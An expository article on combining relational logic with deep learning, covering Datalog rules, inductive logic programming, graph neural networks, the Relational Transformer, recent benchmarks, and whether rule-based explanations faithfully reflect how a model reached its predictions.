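# Combining relational logic with deep learning for faithful, explainable models of structured data

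## Relations, rules, networks and what makes an explanation faithful

Models that combine relational logic with deep learning use explicit rules and neural networks to predict facts about things and the relations between them. They belong to neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines logical reasoning with neural learning. They work on structured data, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds, medical records that link patients to diagnoses and drugs, and company databases that link customers to orders. A person can read and check the rules, while the network can learn regularities that nobody has written down. Much of the interest in these models comes from the hope that they can explain a prediction by citing a rule that reflects how they reached it.

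### A family database

A small family is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Abe is Homer's father, and Homer is the father of Bart and Lisa.

```
person(abe)   person(homer)   person(bart)   person(lisa)
parent(abe, homer)   parent(homer, bart)   parent(homer, lisa)
```

Each entry is a fact. A predicate, here `person` or `parent`, names a property or relation, and a fact applies it to particular things. A rule generalises over things:

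```
grandparent(X, Y) if parent(X, U) and parent(U, Y)
```

The capital letters are variables that can stand for anyone. The part before "if" is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body. The head holds whenever every condition in the body holds. The rule contains no names from this family, so it applies unchanged to any other family.

Grounding a rule means replacing its variables with particular things. With four people and three variables, the grandparent rule has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ground instances. The body is true in only two, where X is Abe, U is Homer and Y is Bart or Lisa, so the rule derives `grandparent(abe, bart)` and `grandparent(abe, lisa)`. With a thousand people, the same rule has a billion ground instances, and writing them all out soon becomes impractical.

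The rule belongs to Datalog, a simple rule language. Datalog has no function symbols, so a term such as "the father of the father of Bart" cannot appear inside a fact, and every variable in a rule's head must also occur in its body. These restrictions limit what Datalog can express, but they guarantee that a computer can always determine whether a fact follows. Datalog without negation is also monotonic, meaning that new facts can add conclusions but never remove them. With negation, new facts can remove conclusions. For example, a rule may conclude that Lisa is childless because the database records no child of hers, but this conclusion no longer follows once someone enters a child. Such a rule relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats every unrecorded fact as false.

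The database can be drawn as a knowledge graph, with a node for each person and an arrow labelled `parent` for each parent fact. Real knowledge graphs are incomplete, and a common task for models in this field is to predict the missing facts.

### Learning the rule from examples

A person wrote the grandparent rule above. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that finds such rules from data. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, state its most common form as follows. The learner receives background knowledge B, a set E⁺ of positive examples and a set E⁻ of negative ones. It must return a hypothesis H, a set of rules, such that

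- H together with B implies every example in E⁺, and
- H together with B implies no example in E⁻.

In the family example, B is the database, the positive examples are `grandparent(abe, bart)` and `grandparent(abe, lisa)`, and the negative ones might be `grandparent(abe, homer)` and `grandparent(homer, bart)`. The candidate "grandparent(X, Y) if parent(X, U) and parent(Z, Y)" implies both positives, but it requires only that X have some child and Y some parent, so it implies both negatives too. Replacing Z with U fixes this, because a child of X must then be a parent of Y.

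A learner has to search for that repair. Some systems start from a rule that is too general and add conditions, others start from the examples and generalise, and more recent ones use a constraint solver for the whole problem. All of them must restrict the rules they consider, because the unrestricted space is infinite. One such restriction is a template like "P(A, B) if Q(A, C) and R(C, B)", which leaves the learner only to choose predicates for P, Q and R. If `parent` is the only candidate for Q and R, the search ends immediately. However, the learner cannot find a rule that doesn't fit the template, even if that rule is the correct one.

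Even a restricted space can be enormous. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, describe a toy problem with eight background predicates, where a rule may have at most four variables and four literals (a literal is the head or a single condition). It has at least 3,183,545 possible rules and, since a hypothesis is any set of rules, at least 2 to the power 3,183,545 hypotheses. Before the search begins, they discard rules that the background knowledge shows to be pointless. In the family database nobody is their own parent, so every rule containing `parent(A, A)` can be discarded. In the best cases, ten seconds of this preprocessing cut learning time from over ten hours to two seconds. However, *On the Complexity of Inductively Learning Guarded Rules* (2021) proves that deciding whether any hypothesis fits the examples is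 NP-complete even for one restricted class of rules, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance.

ILP also has a reputation for being brittle. Under the strict definition a single mislabelled example can rule out the correct hypothesis. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, call symbolic methods inherently brittle and poor with noise, and *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) traces the weakness to the two formal conditions. The criticism fits the definition better than it fits the software. Most ILP systems do learn from noisy examples, as Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, because they replace the strict conditions with a cost to minimise. One cost in current use is

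```
cost(H) = literals in H + false positives + false negatives
```

The grandparent dataset printed by Zhang and colleagues illustrates this. It covers nine people, with seven positive and eight negative examples. If the learner has the `parent` predicate, the grandparent rule has three literals and makes no errors, for a total of 3, while an empty hypothesis misses all seven positive examples, for a total of 7. If one parent-child pair is mislabeled as a grandparent pair, the correct rule's total rises to 4. Adding a second rule, "grandparent(X, Y) if parent(X, Y)", would remove that error but add two literals, for a total of 5, so the learner keeps only the correct rule, with its one error.

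The same arithmetic shows how much depends on background knowledge. The dataset as printed has `father` and `mother` predicates but no `parent`. Without a definition of `parent`, the concept splits into four rules (father's father, father's mother and so on), each with three literals and covering at most two examples. By this measure, learning nothing scores better than learning any of the four.

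Researchers now combine noise-tolerant rule learners with neural networks. *HyDI* (2026) describes an ensemble that classifies chemicals in the ChEBI ontology, a catalogue of chemical classes. The ensemble runs the ILP system Popper with three weightings of false positives and false negatives, then assigns each of the most specific classes to a learned rule or a deep network, whichever does better.

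### One layer of a graph neural network

The neural half of the field often uses a graph neural network (GNN), which gives every node a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it from the vectors of the node's neighbours. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, write one layer in a form equivalent to this:

```
new(v) = σ( b + A·old(v) + Σ_c B_c · Σ_u old(u) )
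```

For each edge label c, the inner sum adds up the vectors of v's neighbours u for which c(v, u) is a fact, and the network multiplies the result by a matrix B_c. The outer sum adds these products over all the labels. The network then adds v's own vector times a matrix A, and a constant vector b, and applies σ, a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the values of A, B_c and b. They are the same at every node, so a trained network can run on a graph of any size.

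For the family, let each vector be a single number that starts at 1 for everyone with a `person` fact. Let A and b be 0, B_parent be 1, and σ be ReLU. The update then replaces each person's number with the sum of their children's numbers. Homer gets 1 + 1 = 2, Abe gets 1, and Bart and Lisa get 0. A second layer with the same weights repeats the step.

| Node | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
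|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Homer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bart | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lisa | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first layer counts children and the second counts grandchildren. If the network predicts `hasgrandchild` for every node whose final number is at least 1, it predicts only `hasgrandchild(abe)`. These weights are easy to interpret because they were chosen by hand, whereas a trained network has many unlabeled numbers per node.

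`hasgrandchild` describes one person, whereas `grandparent` relates two. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) notes that a basic GNN produces vectors for nodes and leaves the edges unchanged. To predict `grandparent(abe, bart)`, a designer can add a function that scores pairs of node vectors, or add nodes that represent pairs of people. Other variants replace the inner sum with a mean or a maximum, and this choice affects which relations the network can express.

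### How the two lines met

Gordon Plotkin's work on generalising logical clauses, around 1970, and Ehud Shapiro's on inducing Prolog programs, in the early 1980s, laid the foundations for inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton founded as a field in 1991. From the late 1990s, statistical relational learning added probabilities. In a Markov logic network, introduced in 2006, each rule has a weight, and a state of the world that breaks a ground instance of the rule becomes less probable but not impossible. Neurosymbolic research also combines learning and reasoning, but with neural networks in place of probabilistic models. Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2024), in *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, found surprisingly little contact between the two communities. Many of the designs still under discussion date from 2016 to 2018: Logic Tensor Networks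 (2016), Neural Theorem Provers and Neural LP (2017), and DeepProbLog and Lifted Relational Neural Networks (2018). De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, fit these and about twenty others into one scheme. In this scheme, a logical formula selects possible states of the world, and a "belief function", usually a neural network, gives each state a weight. Inference then adds up the weights of the selected states.

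### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the family records also contain surnames, and a trained network predicts `grandparent(abe, bart)`. An explanation tool prints, "Abe is a parent of Homer, and Homer is a parent of Bart." This is true, and it is the reason a person would give. But if the network relied on a shared surname and a large age gap, the explanation misstates how the network made its prediction. A user who trusts it will be surprised when the network misses a grandmother with a different surname.

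In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning. They warn that explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning.

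Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test faithfulness, and neither can measuring whether explanations help people do a task. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the word highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with how the model worked. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a separate, third quality and says that reliable ways to measure all three are hard to design. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other, and this applies to models built from rules too.

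They also doubt that anyone will achieve strict faithfulness, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They recommend judging faithfulness by degrees. They were writing about language processing, where explanations are often highlighted words. Logical rules allow a stricter test, because a rule makes its own predictions, which we can compare with the network's.

### Sound rules and complete rules

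Take any dataset D. Let R(D) be the facts that a set of rules R derives from it in one step, and M(D) the facts that a model M predicts from it. The definitions in Morris and colleagues then read:

- R is sound for M if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every dataset D.
- R is complete for M if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every dataset D.

Rules that are both are equivalent to the model. For the two-layer network above, this rule is equivalent as far as `hasgrandchild` is concerned:

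```
hasgrandchild(X) if parent(X, U) and parent(U, Y) and person(Y)
```

Raising the network's threshold from 1 to 2 makes the rule unsound. Predictions on the original database don't change, because Abe scores 2. But if Lisa is deleted, his score falls to 1, and the network no longer predicts `hasgrandchild(abe)` even though the rule still derives it. Agreement on the available data therefore cannot establish that a rule is sound.

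Completeness fails if the threshold is set back to 1 and `bart` replaces Y throughout the rule. This narrower rule is sound, because the network predicts everything the rule derives. But in a family where Lisa is the only grandchild, the network makes a prediction that the rule does not derive.

A sound rule is enough to explain a single prediction, because the facts that satisfy its body guarantee the prediction whatever else the dataset contains. A prediction can have several such explanations. The path from Abe through Homer to Bart is sufficient, and so is the path to Lisa, although the network added up both. Explaining the whole model requires a set of rules equivalent to it, which may not exist. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) constructs a network that gives a node a property exactly when at least half of its neighbours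 have it. First-order logic cannot express that condition, even though it has negation and quantifiers that Datalog lacks. Yet the paper shows how to find a sound first-order rule for every individual prediction of such a network.

Equivalence concerns only outputs, so two networks could compute `hasgrandchild` through different internal steps and have the same equivalent rule. Calling that rule a faithful account of both networks assumes that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind much work on faithfulness. The assumption matters little when the goal is to predict what a model will do on new data, but identifying the internal steps that produced an answer requires further evidence.

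A rule can also be sound for a model without being true of the world. Morris and Horrocks found that networks with good test scores had learned some nonsensical rules, and those rules were sound for the networks. Such a rule is useless as a description of families or molecules, but a developer can use it to predict exactly which mistake the network will make whenever the rule's body holds. Similarly, rules are complete here if they derive all of a model's predictions, right or wrong, whereas in ILP a complete hypothesis implies all the positive examples, which come from the world.

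## Why relational structure is said to matter for explanation

Soundness and completeness test a rule against an existing model. Many researchers also claim that how a model takes in and processes its data limits which explanations of it can be true. They argue that a fixed list of features cannot express that some person links two others, that rules with variables apply unchanged to new people and larger families, and that people can inspect and correct a model that computes with named relations.

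### A linking person in a fixed list of features

Most machine-learning methods take a table with one row per example and a fixed number of columns. A family or a molecule doesn't fit that format naturally, and neither does a train with any number of cars, the example in Šír (2026), *Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Relational Logic via Differentiable Semantics*. In a table about families, the row for the pair (Abe, Bart) might hold their ages, the number of Abe's children and the number of Bart's recorded parents. An explanation built from these columns can cite "Abe has one child" and "Bart has one recorded parent", but both statements would still be true if Abe's child were unrelated to Bart.

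The argument is too strong as stated, because a fixed list of columns can include "there is some U" if someone chose that condition in advance. For example, a designer can add a column that counts the people U for whom `parent(X, U)` and `parent(U, Y)` both hold, and fill it with an ordinary database query. The difficulty arises when nobody has chosen the condition and the columns only summarise the linked rows one property at a time.

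Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen*, work through such a case. Each row i of one table has a set R_i of linked rows in a second table, and the second table has two yes-or-no columns, a and b. The label to predict is

```
y_i = max over j in R_i of (a_j AND b_j)
```

so it is 1 when at least one linked row has both properties. Let the linked rows be a person's children, and let the properties be playing an instrument and being left-handed:

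| Person | First child | Second child | Musicians | Left-handers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | both | neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | musician only | left-handed only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model that receives only the two counts gets identical inputs for Ann and Ben, so it must be wrong about one of them.

Xu and his co-author David Wipf helped develop RDBLearn, a system that flattens databases into this kind of summary, and the paper defends the approach. One reply is that every summary that loses information fails on some tasks. With two children and two properties, there are 16 possible inputs and 65,536 (2^16) ways to label them. A summary that merges any two inputs is inadequate for half of those labellings. A designer can't easily add every combination either, because a table with 96 columns has 4,560 pairs of columns, and nobody can tell beforehand which pair will matter.

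The remaining reply is that the predictor can combine the summaries itself. Xu and colleagues tested this on artificial databases with 4,000 labelled rows, each linked to 2 to 20 others. The labels depended on two of up to 96 columns. RDBLearn only approximated most of the relevant combinations, but it stayed competitive with KumoRFM-2, a commercial model pretrained for relational data.

That defends its accuracy well, but it doesn't help with explanation. A model that estimates "some child has both" from two counts may be right about most people, but in Ann's case it relies on the counts, which apply equally to Ben. Flattening does have one advantage here, because its columns are database queries that a person can read, notice a missing condition in, and correct (language models can now write them too). When the researchers added the decisive combination as a column in a clinical-trials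 database, RDBLearn improved consistently, while KumoRFM-2 and another pretrained relational model gained less and in some cases nothing.

### New people and larger families

The grandparent rule works equally well for a family of any size. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, made the classic case for building this kind of reuse into neural networks. They argued that a network that applies the same function to every object and every relation should cope better with new combinations of familiar parts. It should also need fewer examples, which is why structured methods were so valuable when data and computing were expensive.

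Some experiments support this. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) cites Neural Logic Machines, which learned sorting and graph reasoning on small instances and then handled larger ones. It also cites a jointly trained neural and symbolic model that generalized from adding short numbers to adding long ones, and from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In all of these tasks, the same rule holds at every size. In other settings, a rule can apply to new data without being true of it. For example, the rule "people with the same surname are related" can be applied to any family database but works badly in a country with few surnames.

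A graph neural network also runs on data of any size, but it cannot reproduce every rule with variables.

### Two triangles and a six-node ring

Take six nodes and join them in a ring. Then take another six and join them as two separate triangles. Read as carbon atoms and bonds, the ring is the skeleton of cyclohexane and the triangles are two molecules of cyclopropane. This rule tells them apart:

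```
intriangle(X) if edge(X, Y) and edge(Y, Z) and edge(Z, X)
```

It holds for all six nodes of the triangles and for none in the ring.

Now run the GNN layer from the previous section on both graphs, giving every node the same starting vector h. Each node has exactly two neighbours, so each one computes

```
new(v) = σ( b + A·h + B·(h + h) )
```

The result is the same at all twelve nodes, so every later layer also starts from equal vectors, whatever the weights. Adding up each graph's vectors doesn't distinguish the graphs, because both totals are six times the same vector. Taking a mean or a maximum over neighbours fails in the same way.

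Šír, citing work by Martin Grohe from 2021, gives the general limit: ordinary GNNs distinguish no more than first-order logic with two variables and counting. Counting allows conditions such as "X has at least two children". Two variables go further than one might expect, because a formula can reuse them. "X has a grandchild" needs only two:

```
there is a Y such that parent(X, Y) and
    there is an X such that parent(Y, X)
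```

The second line of the formula does not refer to the original X, so it can reuse that letter for the grandchild. The formula therefore needs only two variables, which is why the two-layer network could compute `hasgrandchild`. Describing a triangle takes three variables at once, because the last edge must return to the node where the first edge began.

`grandparent(X, Y)` also needs three variables, since X and Y must both remain available while U links them. Suppose the database gains a second family of the same shape, in which Ivan is the father of Karl, and Karl is the father of Mia and Tom. If names are not part of the input, Mia ends up with the same vector as Bart, so a function that scores pairs of node vectors gives `grandparent(abe, mia)` the same score as `grandparent(abe, bart)`. The network may have used the facts that Abe has a child with children and that Bart has a parent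 with a parent, but it cannot have used the fact that Homer is both that child and that parent. A natural-sounding explanation that names Homer as the link is therefore false of this network.

Designers can avoid the limit by encoding the data as a different graph, for example one with extra nodes for pairs of objects. Šír reports results for fifteen kinds of planning problem. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the average number of pairs of states that GNNs failed to distinguish fell from about 645 with one encoding to below 1 with another. Average evaluation time across the problems rose from 1.17 to 13.74 seconds. In five of the fifteen kinds, GNNs confused no pairs under any encoding, so how much the limit matters depends heavily on the domain.

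### Inspection, correction and explanations fitted afterwards

Suppose a network reads parent facts from scanned birth records, and the system applies the grandparent rule to them. It wrongly concludes that Abe is Nora's grandfather. A user can trace this conclusion to a misread record and delete `parent(homer, nora)`, which also removes every conclusion that depended on that fact. Marra and colleagues count this ability to trace and correct errors as a main benefit of keeping the symbolic part explicit. They add that such a trace is faithful only to the symbolic computation. It doesn't explain why the network misread the record, and it is useful only if the network's `parent` means what people mean by the word. Ordinary concept bottleneck models allow the same kind of correction, but their fixed list of concepts causes problems on relational tasks.

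The usual alternative is to train an opaque model and then fit a simpler one to its behaviour. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against this in 2019. Rudin argued that a simple model that always matched the opaque one could replace it, while one that matches it in only 90% of cases gives a wrong explanation in the other 10%. Rudin concluded that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that people can interpret directly, and held that these are often just as accurate on structured data with meaningful features.

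Defenders of post-hoc explanations can reply that an approximation is still useful when its users know how closely it matches the model. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly propose judging faithfulness by degree.

For relational models, the sound rules that Morris and Horrocks found for single predictions are a better reply to Rudin's objection. Such a rule could not replace the network, but it never misdescribes what the network predicts, so an explanation can be partial without being wrong. The objection counts against approximate explanations, but much less against rules proved sound.

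### The Relational Transformer

Rudin's remark about accuracy matters in practice because people will not readily give up an opaque model that predicts better. The leading example on relational databases is the Relational Transformer (RT), which uses no logical rules. Ranjan, Hudovernik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Relational Transformer*.

RT turns every cell of a database into a vector that combines the cell's value with an encoding of a phrase such as "age of user". Training hides some cells, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. It does so through attention, in which each cell's vector takes in a weighted mixture of other cells' vectors. Four kinds of attention layer differ in which cells they allow to mix:

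- column attention mixes cells in the same column;
- feature attention mixes cells in the same row, and adds cells from the rows it points to;
- neighbor attention adds cells from the rows that point to it;
- full attention mixes everything.

If each person's row has a column pointing to the father's row, feature attention can pass Homer's age to Bart, and neighbor attention can pass Bart's age to Homer. The model has the links between tables built in, but it never computes `parent` or `grandparent` as a named relation.

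RT also transfers to databases it was not trained on, which weakens the claim that transfer needs rules with variables. Without further training, it averaged 69.7 AUROC on ten classification tasks from unseen databases. AUROC is the percentage of the time that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 50. Averaging each customer's or driver's past labels scored 66.7. When Ranjan and colleagues removed those labels from the input, the model's average fell from 70.1 to 53.8 (on a slightly different run). Most of what transferred was therefore the ability to extrapolate from an entity's own history, which is very different from applying a rule like `grandparent` to people the model has never seen.

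### The July 2026 benchmark

Akhter, Samad and Ajendla (2026), in *A Fair Benchmarking of Deep Relational Database Learning Models*, compared RT with four other methods on five databases, with one classification and one regression task for each. They varied which tables the models received: only the target table at 0 hops, also the tables linked directly to it at 1 hop, and also the tables linked to those at 2 hops. LightGBM, which builds decision trees, and TabPFN 2.5, a Transformer pretrained on artificial single tables, received the linked tables as summary columns. The other two methods were Griffin, a GNN, and DBFormer, which combines a GNN with a Transformer.

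| Method | Average classification rank at 0 / 1 / 2 hops | AUROC on study-outcome at 0 / 1 / 2 hops |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 2.0 / 4.2 / 3.8 | 72.1 / 62.3 / 65.4 |
| TabPFN 2.5 | 3.2 / 3.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 67.2 / 68.4 |
| DBFormer | 4.6 / 4.4 / 3.8 | 53.8 / 49.8 / 50.2 |
| Griffin | 3.6 / 2.2 / 2.4 | 67.0 / 67.9 / 66.9 |
| RT | 1.6 / 1.2 / 1.0 | 65.6 / 69.4 / 70.2 |

RT ranks best at every distance, including 0 hops, where it has no linked tables. Its average AUROC over the five tasks rises only from 75.5 to 76.3 between 0 and 2 hops, while Griffin's rises from 58.8 to 72.1. Linked tables clearly carry information, but they don't account for most of RT's lead.

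Study-outcome, a task on clinical-trial records, is an exception to the trend. LightGBM's score falls from 72.1 to 65.4 as tables are added, and its single-table score is the best of any method at any distance. The task has only about 12,000 training rows, so the extra columns may have made it easier to fit noise. RT also had the best average rank on regression, but that result deserves less weight. On one task the reported errors range from 0.45 for RT to 55.14 for DBFormer, which suggests that the methods' errors were not on the same scale.

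Other comparisons from 2026 rank flattened tables much closer to the top. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (Hayler, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 21 tasks under common rules. The team's own model, TabPFN-Rel, which flattens the database, ranked first among models tuned by the same procedure, and a version of RT with its own tuning ranked first overall. Most of the team works for the company that makes TabPFN, a conflict of interest they declare. On study-outcome, TabPFN-Rel scored 76.5, the RT version scored 72.4, and LightGBM, using a single table, scored 71.5. LightGBM's fall in the July benchmark was therefore probably due more to how the tables were added than to a lack of useful information in them.

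Hayler and colleagues also found a fault in some earlier evidence for relational models. Gu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reported in *RelBench v2* that a GNN beat LightGBM by 93.7 to 50.0 at predicting whether a clinical trial admits adults. But LightGBM had received only missing values at test time in this group of tasks, so its score of 50 does not show how well a model can predict from a single table.

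Xu and colleagues also found that flattening outperformed most pretrained relational models, although KumoRFM-2 did better on one set of regression tasks. Training partly explains the apparent conflict with the July ranking. *RT-J* (2026) describes a larger successor to RT, pretrained without any of the databases used to evaluate it. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, this successor averaged 69.9 on eight classification tasks without task-specific training and 76.0 after training on each task, while TabPFN-Rel averaged 76.7.

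### Accuracy and explanation

The evidence suggests that using linked tables improves accuracy, but it does not support the idea that a model needs logical rules to use them. RT and the flattened tables are both competitive, and which is more accurate depends on the tuning, the task and who runs the comparison.

None of these benchmarks measured explanations, so RT's rank is not evidence that anyone can explain its predictions. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that if a product's row points to two users, one as buyer and one as seller, RT cannot tell which is which. It would also confuse mother and father in a family table with a separate column for each, unless another column distinguished them. If it did confuse them, an explanation that cited a maternal grandmother would have no basis in the model. Flattened tables have readable columns, but TabPFN processes them with a Transformer, so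 reading the columns does not show how the model used them.

An explanation can truthfully name Homer only if the prediction depends on the same person being Abe's child and Bart's parent. The grandparent rule guarantees this dependence, and a purpose-built column makes it possible. A GNN that scores separate node vectors rules it out in the two-family example above. RT would have to be tested for it, for instance by changing which child is Bart's parent and checking whether the prediction changes.

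## Feeding logical features to a network

The oldest way to combine logic with a neural network is to fill a table with many columns that each record a logical condition, then train an ordinary network on it. For example, a column can record whether the same person is both Abe's child and Bart's parent. Researchers call the first step propositionalisation, because it turns conditions with variables into true-or-false statements, or propositions, about each example. A person can read the definition of every input, but the network combines the inputs using thousands of learned weights, which are much harder to read.

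### From a family to a table

Suppose the task is to predict `grandparent(X, Y)` for pairs of different people. A feature is a condition on the pair, with the value 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Here are four:

```
F1(X, Y) if parent(X, U) and person(Y)       X has a child
F2(X, Y) if person(X) and parent(V, Y)       Y has a parent
F3(X, Y) if parent(X, U) and parent(U, Y)    a child of X is a parent of Y
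F4(X, Y) if parent(X, Y)                     X is a parent of Y
```

Database queries turn each pair into a row. Under the closed-world assumption, F1 is 0 for Bart because the database records no child of his.

| Pair | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Grandparent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abe, Bart | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Abe, Lisa | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Abe, Homer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Homer, Bart | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
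| Bart, Lisa | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

A network is then trained on these features in the usual way. A single-unit network that computes F3 − 0.5 and predicts "yes" when the result is positive is right about every pair in this family. So is one that computes F1 + F2 − F4 − 1.5, although it gives F3 no weight. Training could produce either one. They differ on the two-family database, where the second network predicts that Abe is Mia's grandfather because Abe has a child, Mia has a parent, and Abe is not that parent.

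The column F3 therefore lets a network use the link through Homer, but does not ensure that it does. The statement "a child of Abe is a parent of Bart" is true, and both networks receive it as a readable input, but it is a faithful explanation of the prediction only for the first network.

### Mode declarations and the most specific clause

A person chose those four features. Chemists may have hundreds of predicates for atoms, bonds and rings, which combine into far too many conditions to list. ILP systems restrict the combinations with mode declarations, a technique from Stephen Muggleton's 1995 system Progol. A declaration for `parent` might be

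```
parent(+person, -person)
```

The plus sign marks an input, which must already have appeared in the rule, and the minus sign marks an output, which may be new. Starting from X, this declaration allows `parent(X, U)` followed by `parent(U, Y)`. It excludes `parent(V, Y)` when V has not appeared before. A designer who wants F2 must add a second declaration, `parent(-person, +person)`. Like the rule templates described earlier, mode declarations make the search manageable but can exclude the right answer.

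They also determine how far a condition is from the example. Abe has depth 0, the people reached from him through one `parent` fact have depth 1, and so on. With a limit on depth, the system can collect everything that the background knowledge implies about an example into one long rule, the most specific clause. Dash, Srinivasan and Baskar (2021), in *Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge into GNNs using Mode-Directed Inverse Entailment*, work through a grandparent example much like this one:

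```
depth 1:  grandparent(abe, bart) if parent(abe, homer)

depth 2:  grandparent(abe, bart) if parent(abe, homer)
              and parent(homer, bart) and parent(homer, lisa)
```

The depth-2 clause is useless as a rule about families because it concerns only these people. But a learner can turn it into the grandparent rule by dropping the condition about Lisa and replacing the names with variables. Muggleton proposed searching only among such generalisations of the most specific clause.

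The clause also includes derived facts, which is how background knowledge gets into the features. For a toxic molecule m1, the recorded facts cover only atoms and bonds, and definitions written by chemists supply the rest:

```
toxic(m1) if atom(m1, a1, carbon) and bond(m1, a1, a2, aromatic) and ...
    and benzene(m1, r1) and benzene(m1, r2) and fused(r1, r2)
```

The last three conditions define a feature that can be computed for any molecule, whether it contains two fused benzene rings. A network that received only atoms and bonds would have to learn this feature from the training data, and a few hundred molecules may not be enough.

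### Deep relational machines

Huma Lodhi introduced deep relational machines (DRMs) in 2013. A DRM is a network with several layers whose inputs are relational features, and Lodhi used an ILP system to select them. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, replaced that selection with random draws:

1. Pick a training example at random.
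2. Build its most specific clause, up to a fixed depth.
3. Take a random subset of the conditions, with variables in place of names.
4. Keep the result as a feature unless it is equivalent to an earlier one of the same length.

The procedure stops after 10,000 draws. Every feature it keeps holds for at least one training example, so on the family database it can never produce a condition such as `parent(X, X)`. It doesn't check whether a feature helps prediction, because training can give a useless input a weight near zero.

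The tests used seven collections of chemical compounds, each with a few hundred to a few thousand examples, and the networks had roughly 2,000 to 7,000 inputs. On the four collections about Alzheimer's drugs, the DRM was more accurate than a carefully tuned ILP system, scoring 89% against 80%, 81% against 77%, 82% against 67% and 93% against 87%. It did worse on DssTox, a toxicity dataset, at 70% against 73%. On mutagenesis, which concerns compounds that damage DNA, the DRM scored 91% and Lodhi's version 90%, so random selection did not reduce accuracy there.

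These were good results for 2018, given how little data the networks had. But as the researchers point out, the experiments included no deep network without the logical features, so they don't show that those features were responsible for the results.

### A logical stand-in for one prediction

A DRM's inputs are readable, but hundreds of them are true of a typical molecule. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore explain one prediction at a time, using a short rule that approximates the network's predictions for similar examples. They adapted the approach from LIME, a 2016 method that fits a simple model to approximate any opaque model near a single prediction.

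The neighbours of a molecule are the training molecules whose rows of features differ from its own in at most five places. The researchers run the network on each neighbour and search for a combination of the molecule's true features that picks out the neighbours with the same predicted class. The score of a rule is its fidelity:

```
fidelity = (same-class neighbours that satisfy the rule
            + other neighbours that do not) / all neighbours
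```

Several rules often tie for the best score, so the researchers chose between them using a ranking of predicates by relevance from a domain expert, R. D. King. For mutagenesis, King ranked atoms and bonds lowest, followed by three-dimensional distances, then functional groups and rings, then two bulk chemical properties, and ranked indicators that experts had already identified highest. Each rule has an interval from the rank of its least relevant predicate to the rank of its most relevant. If two rules have equal fidelity, one with the interval [4, 4] beats one with [1, 4].

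The method can also rearrange a rule into named groups that keep highly relevant conditions together. One carcinogenesis network had 2,196 inputs, of which 397 were true for the compound being explained. The stand-in used five, and the regrouped version separated some laboratory test results from conditions about individual atoms. The expert classified the compound correctly when shown the explanation, but this was a single case.

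| Dataset | DRM accuracy | Fidelity of stand-in | Average neighbours | Choices changed by the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 91% | 99% | 5 | 82% |
| Carcinogenesis | 68% | 99% | 3 | 77% |
| DssTox | 70% | 87% | 19 | 0% |
| Amine | 89% | 98% | 9 | 38% |
| Choline | 81% | 89% | 14 | 27% |
| Scop | 82% | 89% | 8 | 27% |
| Toxic | 93% | 94% | 12 | 24% |

The fidelity figures are high partly because the test is easy. Neighbours differ in at most five of several thousand features, so if the network puts them all in one class, a rule that tests for any single feature they share will match the network on every neighbour. For mutagenesis and carcinogenesis, the average rule contained only one feature. The scores also appear to come from the same neighbours that guided the search. With a limit of ten differences, the average mutagenesis neighbourhood grew from 5 molecules to 20, and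 fidelity fell to 96%.

A rule can have perfect fidelity even if it relies on a feature the network doesn't use. In the family example, the rule "grandparent if F3" agrees with the network F1 + F2 − F4 − 1.5 on every pair in the first family, so its fidelity there is 100%, but the network gives F3 no weight.

The expert's ranking doesn't help with this problem. It makes an explanation more plausible to a chemist, and has no bearing on which features the network used. In fact, the last column of the table is a reason for caution. For mutagenesis, the ranking changed the chosen explanation about four times in five, so the network's behaviour near the example had usually left more than one candidate. (DssTox shows no changes because all its predicates had the same rank.)

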